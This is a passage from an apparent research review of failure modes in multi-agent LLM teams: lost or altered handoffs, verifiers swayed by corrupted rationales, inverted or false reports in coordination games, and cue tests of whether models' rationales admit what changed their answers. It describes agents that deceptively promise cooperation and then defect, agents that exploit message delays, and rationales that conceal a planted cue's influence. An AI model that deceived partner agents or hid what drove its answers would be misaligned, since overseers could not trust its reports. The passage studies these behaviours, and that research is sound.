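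The main score is the chance that the judge rates the flawed copy of a note below the clean one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The judge's eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed copy added or altered something, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out. When the judge saw a single note, as it would in practice, no version flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than clean ones.

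Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Their results support this, since rewording the question or asking it more often didn't produce usable detection. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the method that caught the most flawed notes found only 36.9% of them. The eight versions ran without reasoning, to keep costs realistic, so they don't show what a model could do with more time.

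Models have the same trouble with a much simpler task. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), a model sees an original document and an edited copy, and has to identify what was removed. The paper reports that models do poorly, and do worse when less is missing. Putting a placeholder in place of the missing text helps substantially. By that logic, a handoff note with an empty "approval" field should be safer than one with no such field.

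The verifier in a team can be worse off than either of these judges, because it may have nothing to compare the message with. People may have less of this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each.

### A second route for the evidence

The layout of a team determines which agents send messages to which. Zhou and colleagues tested three:

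- In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor delegates the task to a worker, receives the evidence, and does both the checking and the deciding.
- The flat layout is the sequential one with an extra link, which carries a copy of the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent.

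With faults inserted, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

Most of the difference between the sequential and flat layouts comes from the extra link. The worker sends a copy of the evidence over this link before the fault affects the handoff, so the evidence still reaches the deciding agent. When the handoff never arrived, switching from the sequential to the flat layout turned 584 failures into successes and caused no new failures, a gain of 66.5 percentage points. When the handoff was altered, the gain was 42.3 points.

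The extra link made almost no difference when the fault occurred earlier, with a gain of less than one point. If the worker never receives the request, it has no evidence to send by either route, and if the observation is damaged, both routes carry the same damage. In a follow-up test, the flat layout failed in all 18 runs when the fault affected every route.

The gap between 53% and 3% therefore depends heavily on the choice of faults, since five of the six occurred at the handoff, where the extra link helps. Zhou and colleagues also compared layouts under five conditions that covered all three fault locations. When those conditions are weighted equally, the flat layout outperforms the sequential one by about 22 points.

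Agents can recover from a lost message without a second route if they can look something up later. The administration tasks required agents to consult a website repeatedly. In 110 DeepSeek runs in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, an observation was lost partway through. The agents later received another table from the site in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the fault removed the handoff instead, the agents had already finished their lookups, and none of the matched runs in those two layouts succeeded.

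The extra link reduced obvious failures much more than silent ones. Among runs with complete records, the sequential layout failed 94.6% of the time and the flat layout 32.1%, but silent failures only fell from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. They made up less than a fifth of failures in the sequential layout and about half in the flat one. An operator who added the extra link and watched the error log would see a large improvement but still have nearly as many unnoticed failures as before.

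Changing the model helped far less than changing the layout. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to another model recovered 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat layout recovered 19.3% to 27.0%. This is expected where the evidence never arrived, because no model can use a message it didn't receive. The result is weaker evidence about incomplete or altered messages, which a much stronger model might be better at spotting. The study tested only three models.

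The routes that messages take between agents matter more than the name of the layout. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the hierarchical layout coped best with agents that made errors. Its accuracy dropped by 5.5 on average, compared with 10.5 for a flat layout and 23.7 for a linear one. The agent at the top of that hierarchy saw several versions of the answer from agents working on the same subtask, while the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy had evidence from only one worker.

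More routes between agents can also create a new way to lose information, because an agent has to combine the messages that arrive. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose messages had not been deliberately damaged. They gave one agent a unique identifier, such as the name of a data source, and checked how far that identifier travelled through the team.

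With GPT-4.1 mini, the identifier got 96% to 100% of the way in layouts that let agents reach each other directly. It got 78% of the way in a branching layout and 50% in one where several branches merge. Across the four models tested, an agent in the merging layout was 1.6 to 5 times as likely to drop the identifier as one in a simple chain.

Mazumder and colleagues give an example from software deployment. One agent specifies a verified software image, and another, working from different information, specifies a different image. A third agent combines the two and writes a configuration file that leaves out the verified image. The file is complete and valid, so it would pass an ordinary check.

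In these tests the choice of model mattered about as much as the layout. On average, the identifier got 94.0% of the way with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 62.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' result, because here the information reached each agent and the models differed in whether they passed it on. The layouts are harder to compare here than in Zhou and colleagues' work, because Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for one layout. Some of the difference between layouts may therefore come from the tasks.

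### When the message is a rationale

Agents also send each other reasons. One agent may propose an answer with a rationale, and a second may check both. How does the rationale affect the second agent's judgement?

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, isolated its effect by changing nothing else. They used 400 questions from the datasets MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA that each require linking several facts. For each question, a verifier always received the same passages of evidence and the same proposed answer. It returned its own final answer and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the proposed answer was supported. DeepSeek V4 Flash served as both the proposing agent and the verifier.

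Depending on the condition, the verifier received the original rationale, a harmless paraphrase, a rationale corrupted in one of two ways, or no rationale. The first kind of corruption replaced a key fact, such as a person, place or date, with an incompatible one. The second changed the rationale so that it pointed to a different answer.

Zhang and Wu ran the test with two sets of instructions. The first asked the verifier only whether the answer was supported, and the second also told it to check the rationale. The table shows how often the verifier's output differed from its output with the original rationale, as a range over the three datasets.

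| Change to the rationale | Support judgement changed, not told to check | Support judgement changed, told to check | Final answer changed, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 0–2.5% | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| Key fact swapped | 10–17.5% | 34–55% | 2–15% |
| Points to another answer | 14–22% | 35–51% | 9–30% |

The corruption changed support judgements much more often than a rerun did. When Zhang and Wu repeated all 400 questions with the original rationale and the checking instructions, 1.5% of the support judgements changed. Paraphrases meant to be harmless changed the judgement little more often than a rerun did. A human audit of 50 paraphrases found only 43 acceptable, and the support judgement never changed among those 43.

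The verifier's final answers changed less often than its support judgements, and at most about a third of the changed judgements came with a changed answer. One reason is that the verifier already had a proposed answer and could repeat it. When Zhang and Wu withheld the proposed answer on HotpotQA, swapped facts changed 13% of the final answers instead of 2%. The swaps still changed 60% of the support judgements, so repeating the proposed answer explains only part of the difference.

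On MuSiQue, the original rationale hardly improved the verifier's accuracy, which was 52.0% with it and 51.5% without it. The share of answers the verifier judged to be supported also barely changed, from 85.5% with the rationale to 86.5% without it. But removing the rationale did change which answers the verifier accepted. Its support judgement changed on 14% of the questions, compared with 3% in the rerun, and the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

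### What the verifier missed

Zhang and Wu had people check a sample of 48 corrupted rationales, of which 42 were valid corruptions. In 13 of those 42, the verifier rejected a correct answer because of the corrupted rationale. In 16, it accepted the output despite the corruption. In one example, the rationale placed a record company's headquarters in New York City instead of Santa Monica, and the verifier accepted it.

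A second annotator then judged 50 outputs without seeing the verifier's decisions. The annotator agreed with the verifier in 19 of the 20 cases where it had switched to rejecting an output because of the corruption. Of the 10 corrupted outputs in the sample that the verifier had accepted, the annotator rejected nine or marked them unclear. The verifier's rejections were therefore usually right, but its acceptances were unreliable. Zhang and Wu chose the cases to be informative, so these numbers don't measure the verifier's general accuracy.

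Damaged rationales also occur when no one has inserted them. Zhang and Wu checked 100 original rationales and found that 11 contained claims the evidence didn't support.

The verifier seems to have accepted some corruptions because of how the question was asked. On HotpotQA, Zhang and Wu replaced the single yes-or-no judgement with separate judgements of whether the evidence supports the answer, whether the rationale matches the evidence, and whether the whole output is acceptable. When a fact in the rationale was swapped, the verifier still judged 90% of the answers to be supported, but it approved only 12% of the rationales and 12% of the whole outputs.

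With the single judgement, the same verifier had accepted 66 of those 100 corrupted outputs. When it had to judge the rationale separately, it found fault with 54 of those 66 rationales. It could evidently detect most of these errors, but a single judgement let a good answer outweigh a bad rationale.

Other models reacted very differently to the corrupted rationales on HotpotQA. Qwen3.7-Plus changed 75% to 77% of its support judgements and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 28%. Paraphrases had little or no effect on either model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, changed only 2% to 8%. It seems to have judged support mainly from the evidence rather than the rationale, although the experiment didn't test how it reached its judgements.

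This makes DeepSeek-R1 hard to mislead, but also a poor checker of rationales. In at least 92% of cases, its judgement was the same whether the rationale was sound or corrupted. A verifier like this one adds little protection for a team that passes rationales along so that mistakes in them can be caught.

### When it is right to reject a right answer

Whether a verifier is wrong to reject a correct answer depends on what it is approving. A test that scored only answers would count the rejection as an error.

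Suppose the evidence is a message from the manager of the York shop asking for 15 units. The proposed answer is to order 15, but the rationale attributes the request to the manager of the Leeds shop. If the team uses only the quantity, which is correct, a verifier that rejects the proposal causes a needless delay. But if the next agent takes the delivery address from the rationale, approving the proposal sends the goods to Leeds. Approval also creates a false record if the company keeps the rationale to document why it spent the money.

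Zhang and Wu likewise note about their own results that the verifier may be right to reject an output as a whole when it includes a corrupted rationale. In one of their examples, the rationale had Fiorello La Guardia as mayor of Chicago instead of New York. The answer was still correct, but the verifier rejected it, which was reasonable because its instructions told it to check the rationale.

The changes that occurred when the verifier had no such instructions are harder to defend. In those runs, it only had to judge whether the answer was supported, and the evidence for the answer hadn't changed. When it switched to rejecting a correct answer, it let a bad argument count against a well-supported conclusion.

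This distinction is harder to draw in fact-checking tasks, because the answer is itself a judgement of whether evidence supports a claim. Anything that shifts that judgement also changes the answer. Zhang and Wu also tested SciFact, which uses scientific claims, and found that corrupted rationales changed 34% to 45% of the final verdicts.

### Lost information and unused information

A team of agents can fail because the deciding agent never received a fact, or because it received the fact and didn't use it properly. A better message would fix only the first problem. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separate the two problems using small artificial tasks for which they can calculate the best possible prediction exactly.

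Information can be lost even when every agent reports accurately. In one example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which was delivered. Both types are equally likely. If each agent reports only the probability that the order and delivery match, both must say 50%, whichever type they know about. If they shared the connector types instead, they could tell whether the two match.

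Chu and Shen measure the loss as

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P^*) - R^*(U)$$

Here $R^*(P^*)$ is the lowest average error achievable from the agents' exact probabilities, and $R^*(U)$ is the lowest achievable from everything the agents know. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With two reports of 50%, the best prediction is 50%, which gives an error of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With the connector types the error is zero, so the format of the messages adds 0.69 to the error even if no model makes a mistake.

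Probabilities are enough in other tasks. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and two sensors that are each right 70% of the time both indicate a fault. If their errors are independent, we can combine their probabilities without seeing the readings themselves. Multiplying the 7 to 3 odds from each sensor gives 49 to 9, or about an 84% chance of a fault.

The models' results followed this pattern. On 60 harder versions of the connector task, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers with each of three models, while sending the facts gave 60. In another task, Chu and Shen varied the theoretical loss over nine settings, and Qwen3.5-27B's extra error stayed within 0.02 of that loss.

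Sometimes the message format can hold the needed fact, but the sender doesn't know which fact that is. In a lookup task, one agent had a manual of 16 or 64 entries and another knew which entry the team needed. With a limit of 64 tokens, a sender that had to guess which entry was needed could fit only some of them in its message, and the team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. The message included the needed entry only 29 times, so many of the correct answers were lucky guesses. When the other agent first told the sender which entry it needed, the team answered all 100 correctly. Telling the sender gave no advantage when the sender could compress the whole manual into the message.

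With a larger manual, a model failed to use some of the information it received. Chu and Shen compressed 1,024 entries into a message that fitted within 256 tokens and checked that all of it arrived. Qwen3.5-27B still got 3 of 25 questions wrong. Given the same prompts and eight times as much room to reason, it got all 25 right. Three errors is a small number, but better communication couldn't have prevented them because nothing was missing from the message.

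Chu and Shen find out which problem caused an error by checking what reached the deciding agent, then giving the same model all the facts to see whether it succeeds. In one test, agents discussed the connector task in turn, and the two Qwen models made 17 errors in total. Each time, a needed fact was missing, and the same model answered correctly once it had all the facts. Three facts mattered, but the first speaker's message limit was so tight that its instructions suggested sending at most two.

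A missing message did not reliably make the receiver cautious. In the lookup task, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B sometimes failed to specify which entry it needed. All 18 of its errors in the versions with back-and-forth messages occurred in these cases. The deciding agent should then have predicted a probability near 50%, but in 17 of the 18 it was completely certain of the wrong answer.

The same distinction between losing information and failing to use it applies to the other experiments. When a handoff never arrives in Zhou and colleagues' sequential layout, information is lost. Zhang and Wu's verifier had the evidence every time, so when it accepted a false rationale, it failed to use that evidence. This conclusion is justified only because the verifier had the evidence before it decided, which is the condition He and colleagues set for such claims.

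The flat layout's results on the software repairs are more puzzling, because an incomplete handoff did more harm than no handoff at all. When the handoff vanished, the layout kept 79% to 100% of its successes, because the deciding agent had a full copy of the evidence from the direct link. When the handoff arrived with part of its content missing, every run failed, even though the deciding agent had the same full copy. The deciding agent may have relied on the incomplete version because the verifier had approved it. Alternatively, the scoring may have failed these runs because the verifier accepted incomplete evidence, whatever the deciding agent did next.

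## How do groups of agents decide when some reports are inverted?

Unlike in the handoff experiments, the right choice in a coordination task depends on what the other agents choose, so a false report about one agent can change what the others should do. In the most direct experiment on this, inverting some agents' actions ruined the group's results, mainly because the inversion changed the moves that counted toward those results as well as the reports, while the agents' own choices changed much less.

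### A hunt that needs three of five

The Stag Hunt is a game about the risk of cooperating. Each hunter can join the others in hunting a stag or catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag without enough help gets nothing.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* describes groups of two to five agents playing this game for up to four rounds. Every agent in a group ran the same model, which was DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The main setting has five agents, and the hunt succeeds if at least three choose Stag. An agent that chooses Stag gets 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that chooses Hare gets 2 either way.

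The agents speak in a fixed order. Each reads everything the earlier speakers reported, then gives an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence justification. Before the game, the simulator picks some agents at random. It inverts every action they choose, changing Stag to Hare and Hare to Stag. It then has the same model write a justification for the new action and puts the result in the transcript before the next agent speaks. The prompt asks agents to consider whether they trust the others' reports, but doesn't mention the inversions.

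The inverted action also counts in the game. If an agent chooses Stag and the simulator changes it to Hare, the others read "Hare" and the hunt has one fewer hunter. The report therefore matches the action that was played, even though the agent chose the other one.

### When does Stag pay?

Suppose that each of the other four agents plays Stag with probability $q$, independently of the rest, and let $K$ be the number who do. An agent that chooses Stag needs at least two of them to join it. Stag pays at least as well as Hare on average if

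$$4 \times P(K \ge 2) \ge 2, \quad \text{or} \quad P(K \ge 2) \ge 0.5$$

To get the chance that at least two join, subtract from 1 the chance that nobody does and the chance that exactly one does:

$$P(K \ge 2) = 1 - (1-q)^4 - 4q(1-q)^3$$

This reaches 0.5 when $q$ is about 0.386. The cutoff is below one half, because the agent needs only two of the other four. If the hunt required four hunters, the cutoff would be 0.614, and if it required all five, it would be 0.841.

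An agent doesn't know $q$, but it can estimate it from the reports. The simplest estimate is the share of Stag reports so far in the round. Another pools those reports with a prior, which is a starting guess. With $k$ Stag reports among $n$, a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 2,

$$\hat{q} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 + k}{2 + n}$$

This is like adding two imaginary reports, one Stag and one Hare.

Suppose the fourth speaker has heard from three agents, two of whom chose Stag. The table shows the best choice under each estimate if the simulator leaves the reports unchanged, and if it inverts one of the Stag reports.

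| Reports | Simple share | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two Stag, one Hare | 0.67, so Stag | 0.60, so Stag |
| One Stag, two Hare | 0.33, so Hare | 0.40, so Stag |

One inverted report changes the simple rule's recommendation but not the pooled rule's. The pooled rule doesn't detect the inversion, since it would give the same 0.40 if two agents really had chosen Hare. It can also lose this protection in later rounds, because the prior is then halfway between 0.5 and the previous round's estimate. If that estimate was 0.2, the prior falls to 0.35 and the same three reports give 0.34, so the rule recommends Hare.

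Both rules are crude because they assume that none of the other four agents has chosen yet. After one Stag and two Hares, the fourth speaker's own Stag would make two, and the hunt's success would then depend on the last speaker. The last speaker would get 4 for choosing Stag and 2 for choosing Hare, so it should choose Stag. If the fourth speaker expects that, it should choose Stag too. An agent that departs from the simple rule may therefore be reasoning better than one that follows it.

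### Chosen actions and executed actions

The researchers calculated success rates from both the actions the agents chose and the actions the game executed. With one agent in five inverted, both rates were 97.2%. With four in five inverted, the agents' choices would have succeeded in 77.8% of rounds, but the executed actions succeeded in 12.3%.

The inversions themselves cause most of that collapse. If all five agents choose Stag and the simulator inverts two of them, three Stags remain and the hunt succeeds. If it inverts three, only two remain and the hunt fails, however well the agents agree. If it inverts four, a group that unanimously chose Hare would end up with four Stags and succeed. At that level, the executed result is very little evidence of whether the agents were trying to cooperate.

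The agents also changed their own choices. Honest agents, whose actions the simulator didn't alter, chose Stag less often as inversions increased. But the agents made many of the choices behind the 77.8% after reading inverted reports, so that figure doesn't measure how the group would have done without distortion. The five-agent games also have no matched condition without inversions, so the fall from 97.2% to 77.8% is the difference between light and heavy distortion.

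The agents don't deserve praise for holding steady. With four agents inverted, the honest agent earned an average of 1.44 per round, less than the 2 it would have earned by always choosing Hare. It would have earned 3.03 if everyone's original choices had counted.

In another test on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the simulator replaced the selected agents' actions with random ones instead of inverting them. The hunt succeeded in 82% of first rounds, compared with 61% under inversion, but the difference was gone by the third round. Random replacement should have some advantage, because a random action matches the original half the time.

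### Do agents follow the reports they see?

Honest agents were more likely to choose Stag when they had seen more Stag reports. Going from no Stag reports to all Stag reports was associated with a 50-percentage-point rise in the probability of choosing Stag (margin of error 42 to 58).

This correlation can't show how inversion affects choices, because its sign depends on whether the analysis accounts for the share of visible Stag reports. Greater exposure to inverted reports was associated with a Stag rate 12 points lower without that adjustment and 30 points higher with it.

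The cutoff rules matched honest agents' choices on 83% to 85% of 2,852 turns. GPT-5.2 matched the best rule 96% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B only about 62%. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often an agent that always chose Stag would have matched the rules, which could be often in games where most reports are Stag. The rates also don't show that the models calculate anything like $\hat{q}$.

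If agents follow the visible reports, they are not necessarily gullible, because payoffs depend on the executed actions and the reports describe those correctly. Testing whether false reports mislead agents would require altering the transcript while executing the original choices, which the researchers leave to future work. Each inverted report also came with a matching justification, so the design can't separate the effect of the reported action from that of the argument for it. The researchers collected the agents' own justifications but did not test whether they were faithful.

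A rule based on proportions may also be the wrong kind of rule. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a political post that some of the accounts it followed had shared. The model shared it at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had, although the proportion was the same. The pooled estimate also depends on the number of reports, but it moves in the opposite direction, falling from 0.25 to 0.21. Sharing a post is a different decision from joining a hunt, so this doesn't refute the Stag Hunt rules, but those rules were tested with at most four other agents and may fail in larger groups.

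The clearest evidence that agents follow each other comes from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), in which agents chose which of 48 new songs to read and recommend. Some saw how many recommendations each song already had, while others, the independent baseline, saw no one else's choices. Seeing the counts shifted recommendations in all 13 models, and the shift was two to three times as large in models without reasoning as in those with it. For every model, when the list put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did.

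The counts were accurate, so this isn't a test of distortion, but it does suggest that a false report could do more harm early in a sequence than late. Following the crowd is also harder to justify here than in the Stag Hunt, because an agent's recommendation doesn't become better when others make the same one.

### A false promise

Agents react strongly when a message about another agent's action turns out to be false. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a Stag Hunt that succeeded only if all four agents chose Stag. Every agent broadcast one word before each round. In some games, one agent always said "stag" and then played Hare. The deception was deliberate, but the study has the clean condition that the five-agent experiment lacks.

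A group with a deceiver in it could never succeed, so its 0% success rate follows from the game's design. The other agents' choices are more informative. They chose Stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. In games without a deceiver, the rate fell from 98% to 91%, so most of the drop was a reaction to the broken promise.

Here the agents that kept choosing Stag were making a mistake, because they got 0 each time and Hare would have given them 3. In every game, Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-V3 switched to Hare permanently after the first betrayal. Qwen2.5 72B did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama 3.3 70B in 3 of 13. El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types of behaviour, but GPT-4o's behaviour varied with the number of players. It played Hare consistently after a betrayal in all 27 of its four-player games, and in only 10 of 27 games with five or six players.

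Agents can also become wary when every message is honest. In another test, each agent saw messages from only two of the other three. All four chose Stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt mentioned this limit, and in every round when it didn't. The researchers suggest that agents who know about the limit worry about the players they can't hear. However, the prompt that left out the limit also left out the number of players. With that prompt, success rose from 70% to 100% even when everyone saw every message, so some of the difference must come from the prompt itself.

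### Accidental moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they score 3 each, and if both defect, they score 1 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, so cooperation depends on what a player expects to happen in later rounds.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies, which then ran as programs in matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite move. The table shows the average payoff per round when two strategies written to be cooperative played each other.

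| Model and how it wrote the strategy | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from the rules | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, then revised after self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, from a real-world scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the rules | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then revised after self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a real-world scenario | 2.64 | 2.51 |

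If both players always tried to cooperate, the flipped moves alone would lower the average payoff from 3 to 2.89. Claude's strategies fell to about 2.07, so nearly all of their loss came from how they reacted to the flips.

Many of the strategies resemble tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose two such players are cooperating and the simulator flips one of A's moves. B sees a defection and defects in the next round, while A goes back to cooperating. A then copies B's defection in the round after that, and they take turns defecting until another flip breaks the pattern. Over a long match with random flips, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points per round. A more forgiving strategy would ignore an isolated defection, but an opponent could exploit it.

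Willis and colleagues then simulated populations in which successful players gradually replaced unsuccessful ones. Noise generally made strategies written to be aggressive more likely to take over. With Claude's revised strategies and equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players at the start, aggressive ones took over in 37 of 100 simulations with noise and 16 of 100 without. The researchers suggest that noise hides aggression, since an opponent can't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. But a group that starts as a third of the population would take over about a third of the time by chance alone, so in this case noise seems to have removed a disadvantage of aggression more than it created an advantage.

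*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares models' moves with the nearest simple rule and finds that they depart from it in 7% to 21% of rounds, with GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 both near the top of that range. Some of those departures may be sensible moves that no simple rule captures, so the figures aren't error rates, and the models can't be treated as simple strategies with random flips added. Still, a group of models already has something like noise in it before anyone adds more.

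### Late messages

Delay can make an accurate message out of date by the time another agent reads it. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 simulated seconds, with a chance to change their move every second. Each change took between 0 and 20 seconds to take effect and reach the other player. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, and each delay had ten trials.

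Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, dropped at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Nishimoto and colleagues explain this U shape with two opposing effects. A delay postpones retaliation, which makes defecting more tempting. A very long delay also slows the exchange of retaliations, so fewer of them fit into the game. A simple simulated player that mostly copies its opponent, with a tendency to defect that grows with the delay, reproduces the U shape. This makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

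The experiment's design may also explain the partial recovery. Agents could see only the last 15 seconds of the game's history. With a 20-second delay, an agent's defection would have dropped out of that history before any reply to it appeared, so the agent couldn't connect the two. The recovery might disappear in a longer game, or if the agents could remember more. All the agents also had the same very agreeable, careless and anxious personality, and their agreeableness made them quick to return to cooperation.

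In a trial with a 5-second delay, one agent concluded that its opponent's failure to retaliate showed patience, and defected again. The researchers take this as evidence that the agent had learned to exploit the delay. The agent may instead have mistaken the delay for goodwill, even though the prompt told it that moves took time to arrive.

### Can messages make choices steadier?

Communication lets errors spread between agents, but agents that can't communicate may not coordinate at all. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a four-player Stag Hunt with a different model in each role. Letting each agent send one word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

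More cooperation can leave the agents worse off. Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and can pay to punish each other. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. When contributions were worth much more, messages raised both contributions and payoffs.

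Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, measured how steadily agents cooperated rather than their payoffs. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. The study used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six descriptions of the situation, such as a business deal or a team project. For each of the 24 combinations of model and description, the researchers drew a smooth curve through the average cooperation rate in each round and measured how far the actual rates were from it. Messages significantly reduced this distance in 17 combinations and never significantly increased it.

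However, a smooth average doesn't mean that agents give the same answer on a rerun. At zero temperature, repeated games were effectively identical, yet in 11 of the 24 combinations without messages, the distance was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that alternated between cooperating and defecting would produce a similar distance, even though their moves would be perfectly predictable. Messages cut the distance to zero or near it in all 11 combinations, perhaps by ending such cycles. In two other combinations, where play had been perfectly smooth, messages made it more erratic.

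Very short messages can also make play less steady in larger groups. In networks of 50 agents, full sentences either made play steadier or made no clear difference. Compared with no messages, one-word messages made play significantly less steady for Gemma 2 9B in two of the three network types and for Qwen2.5 7B in one. Lore and Heydari suggest that one word gives the receiver too little context to interpret it, but Falcon 3 7B became steadier with one-word messages in two of the same network types.

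## Do rationales mention the distortion that changed the decision?

Rationales often don't mention the distortion, at least when researchers plant a misleading cue. The share that mention the cue ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the model, the cue, which text the researchers read and how they count mentions. There is much less evidence on accidental distortion.

### The cue test

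Suppose a model answers A to an exam question. An experimenter asks the question again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and the model answers C. If its rationale discusses only the chemistry, a reader can't tell that the professor made a difference. The standard test counts such cases in four steps:

1. Run the question without the cue and record the answer.
2. Run it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
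3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer.
4. Check whether the rationale from the second run mentions the cue.

The result is the acknowledgment rate:

$$\text{acknowledgment rate} = \frac{\text{switches whose rationale mentions the cue}}{\text{all switches to the cued answer}}$$

The third step matters because a model that ignored the cue has no influence to report.

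Turpin and colleagues published an early version in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they biased the prompts in subtle ways, for instance by always putting the correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the arrangement and instead contained reasons for whatever answer the model had picked.

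In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on two models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are well behind today's strongest.

### Switches that would have happened anyway

A model may change its answer on a rerun, and sometimes it will switch to the cued option by chance. Suppose 120 answers switch to the cued option and 45 of their rationales mention the cue. The raw acknowledgment rate is 45/120, or 37.5%. To estimate how many switches were due to chance, the experimenter reruns the questions without the cue and counts how many answers switch to the option the cue would have named. If 30 do, the cue caused about 90 of the original switches, and the corrected rate is 45/90, or 50%.

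This correction assumes that all 45 mentions belong to the 90 switches that the cue caused. But the cue was in the prompt every time, so a rationale can mention it even where it made no difference. If $k$ of the mentions come from chance switches, the rate is

$$\frac{45-k}{90}$$

If rationales mention the cue equally often in both groups, $k$ is about 11 and the rate is again 37.5%. If the rationales for all 30 chance switches mentioned the cue, the rate would be only 16.7%. So 50% is the highest rate that fits these numbers.

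Chance switches would be a bigger problem in a test with typos. When a cue suggests a particular answer, the experimenter can discard switches to any other. Typos don't suggest an answer, so the experimenter has to count every switch, including all those that a rerun would have produced anyway.

### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the cue test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models had 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, once without a cue and once with each of six cues. Five cues were sentences or tags that named a wrong answer. The sixth only moved a wrong answer to the first position, and it rarely changed a model's answer.

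The written cues produced 10,276 switches. Young scored the rationales in two ways, and the results differ widely:

| Written cue | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
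| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the rationale depended on the cue to reach its answer, which is closer to testing whether the rationale acknowledges the cue's influence. The other method accepted any rationale that matched a list of phrases, and passed only the rest to a panel of three models. Its phrase search is closer to testing whether the rationale mentions the cue. A rationale that includes "the professor thinks C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C would pass the phrase search but might fail Claude's test.

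The rates for individual models, as judged by Claude, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young says the ranking of the models is stable across the two methods, but some models change rank considerably. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranks third and ninth, respectively.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate in Young's study was 74.8%, almost double its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's cues were more explicit, the scoring criteria differed, and the hosted model may have changed between the studies. A model therefore doesn't have a single acknowledgment rate that an operator could look up.

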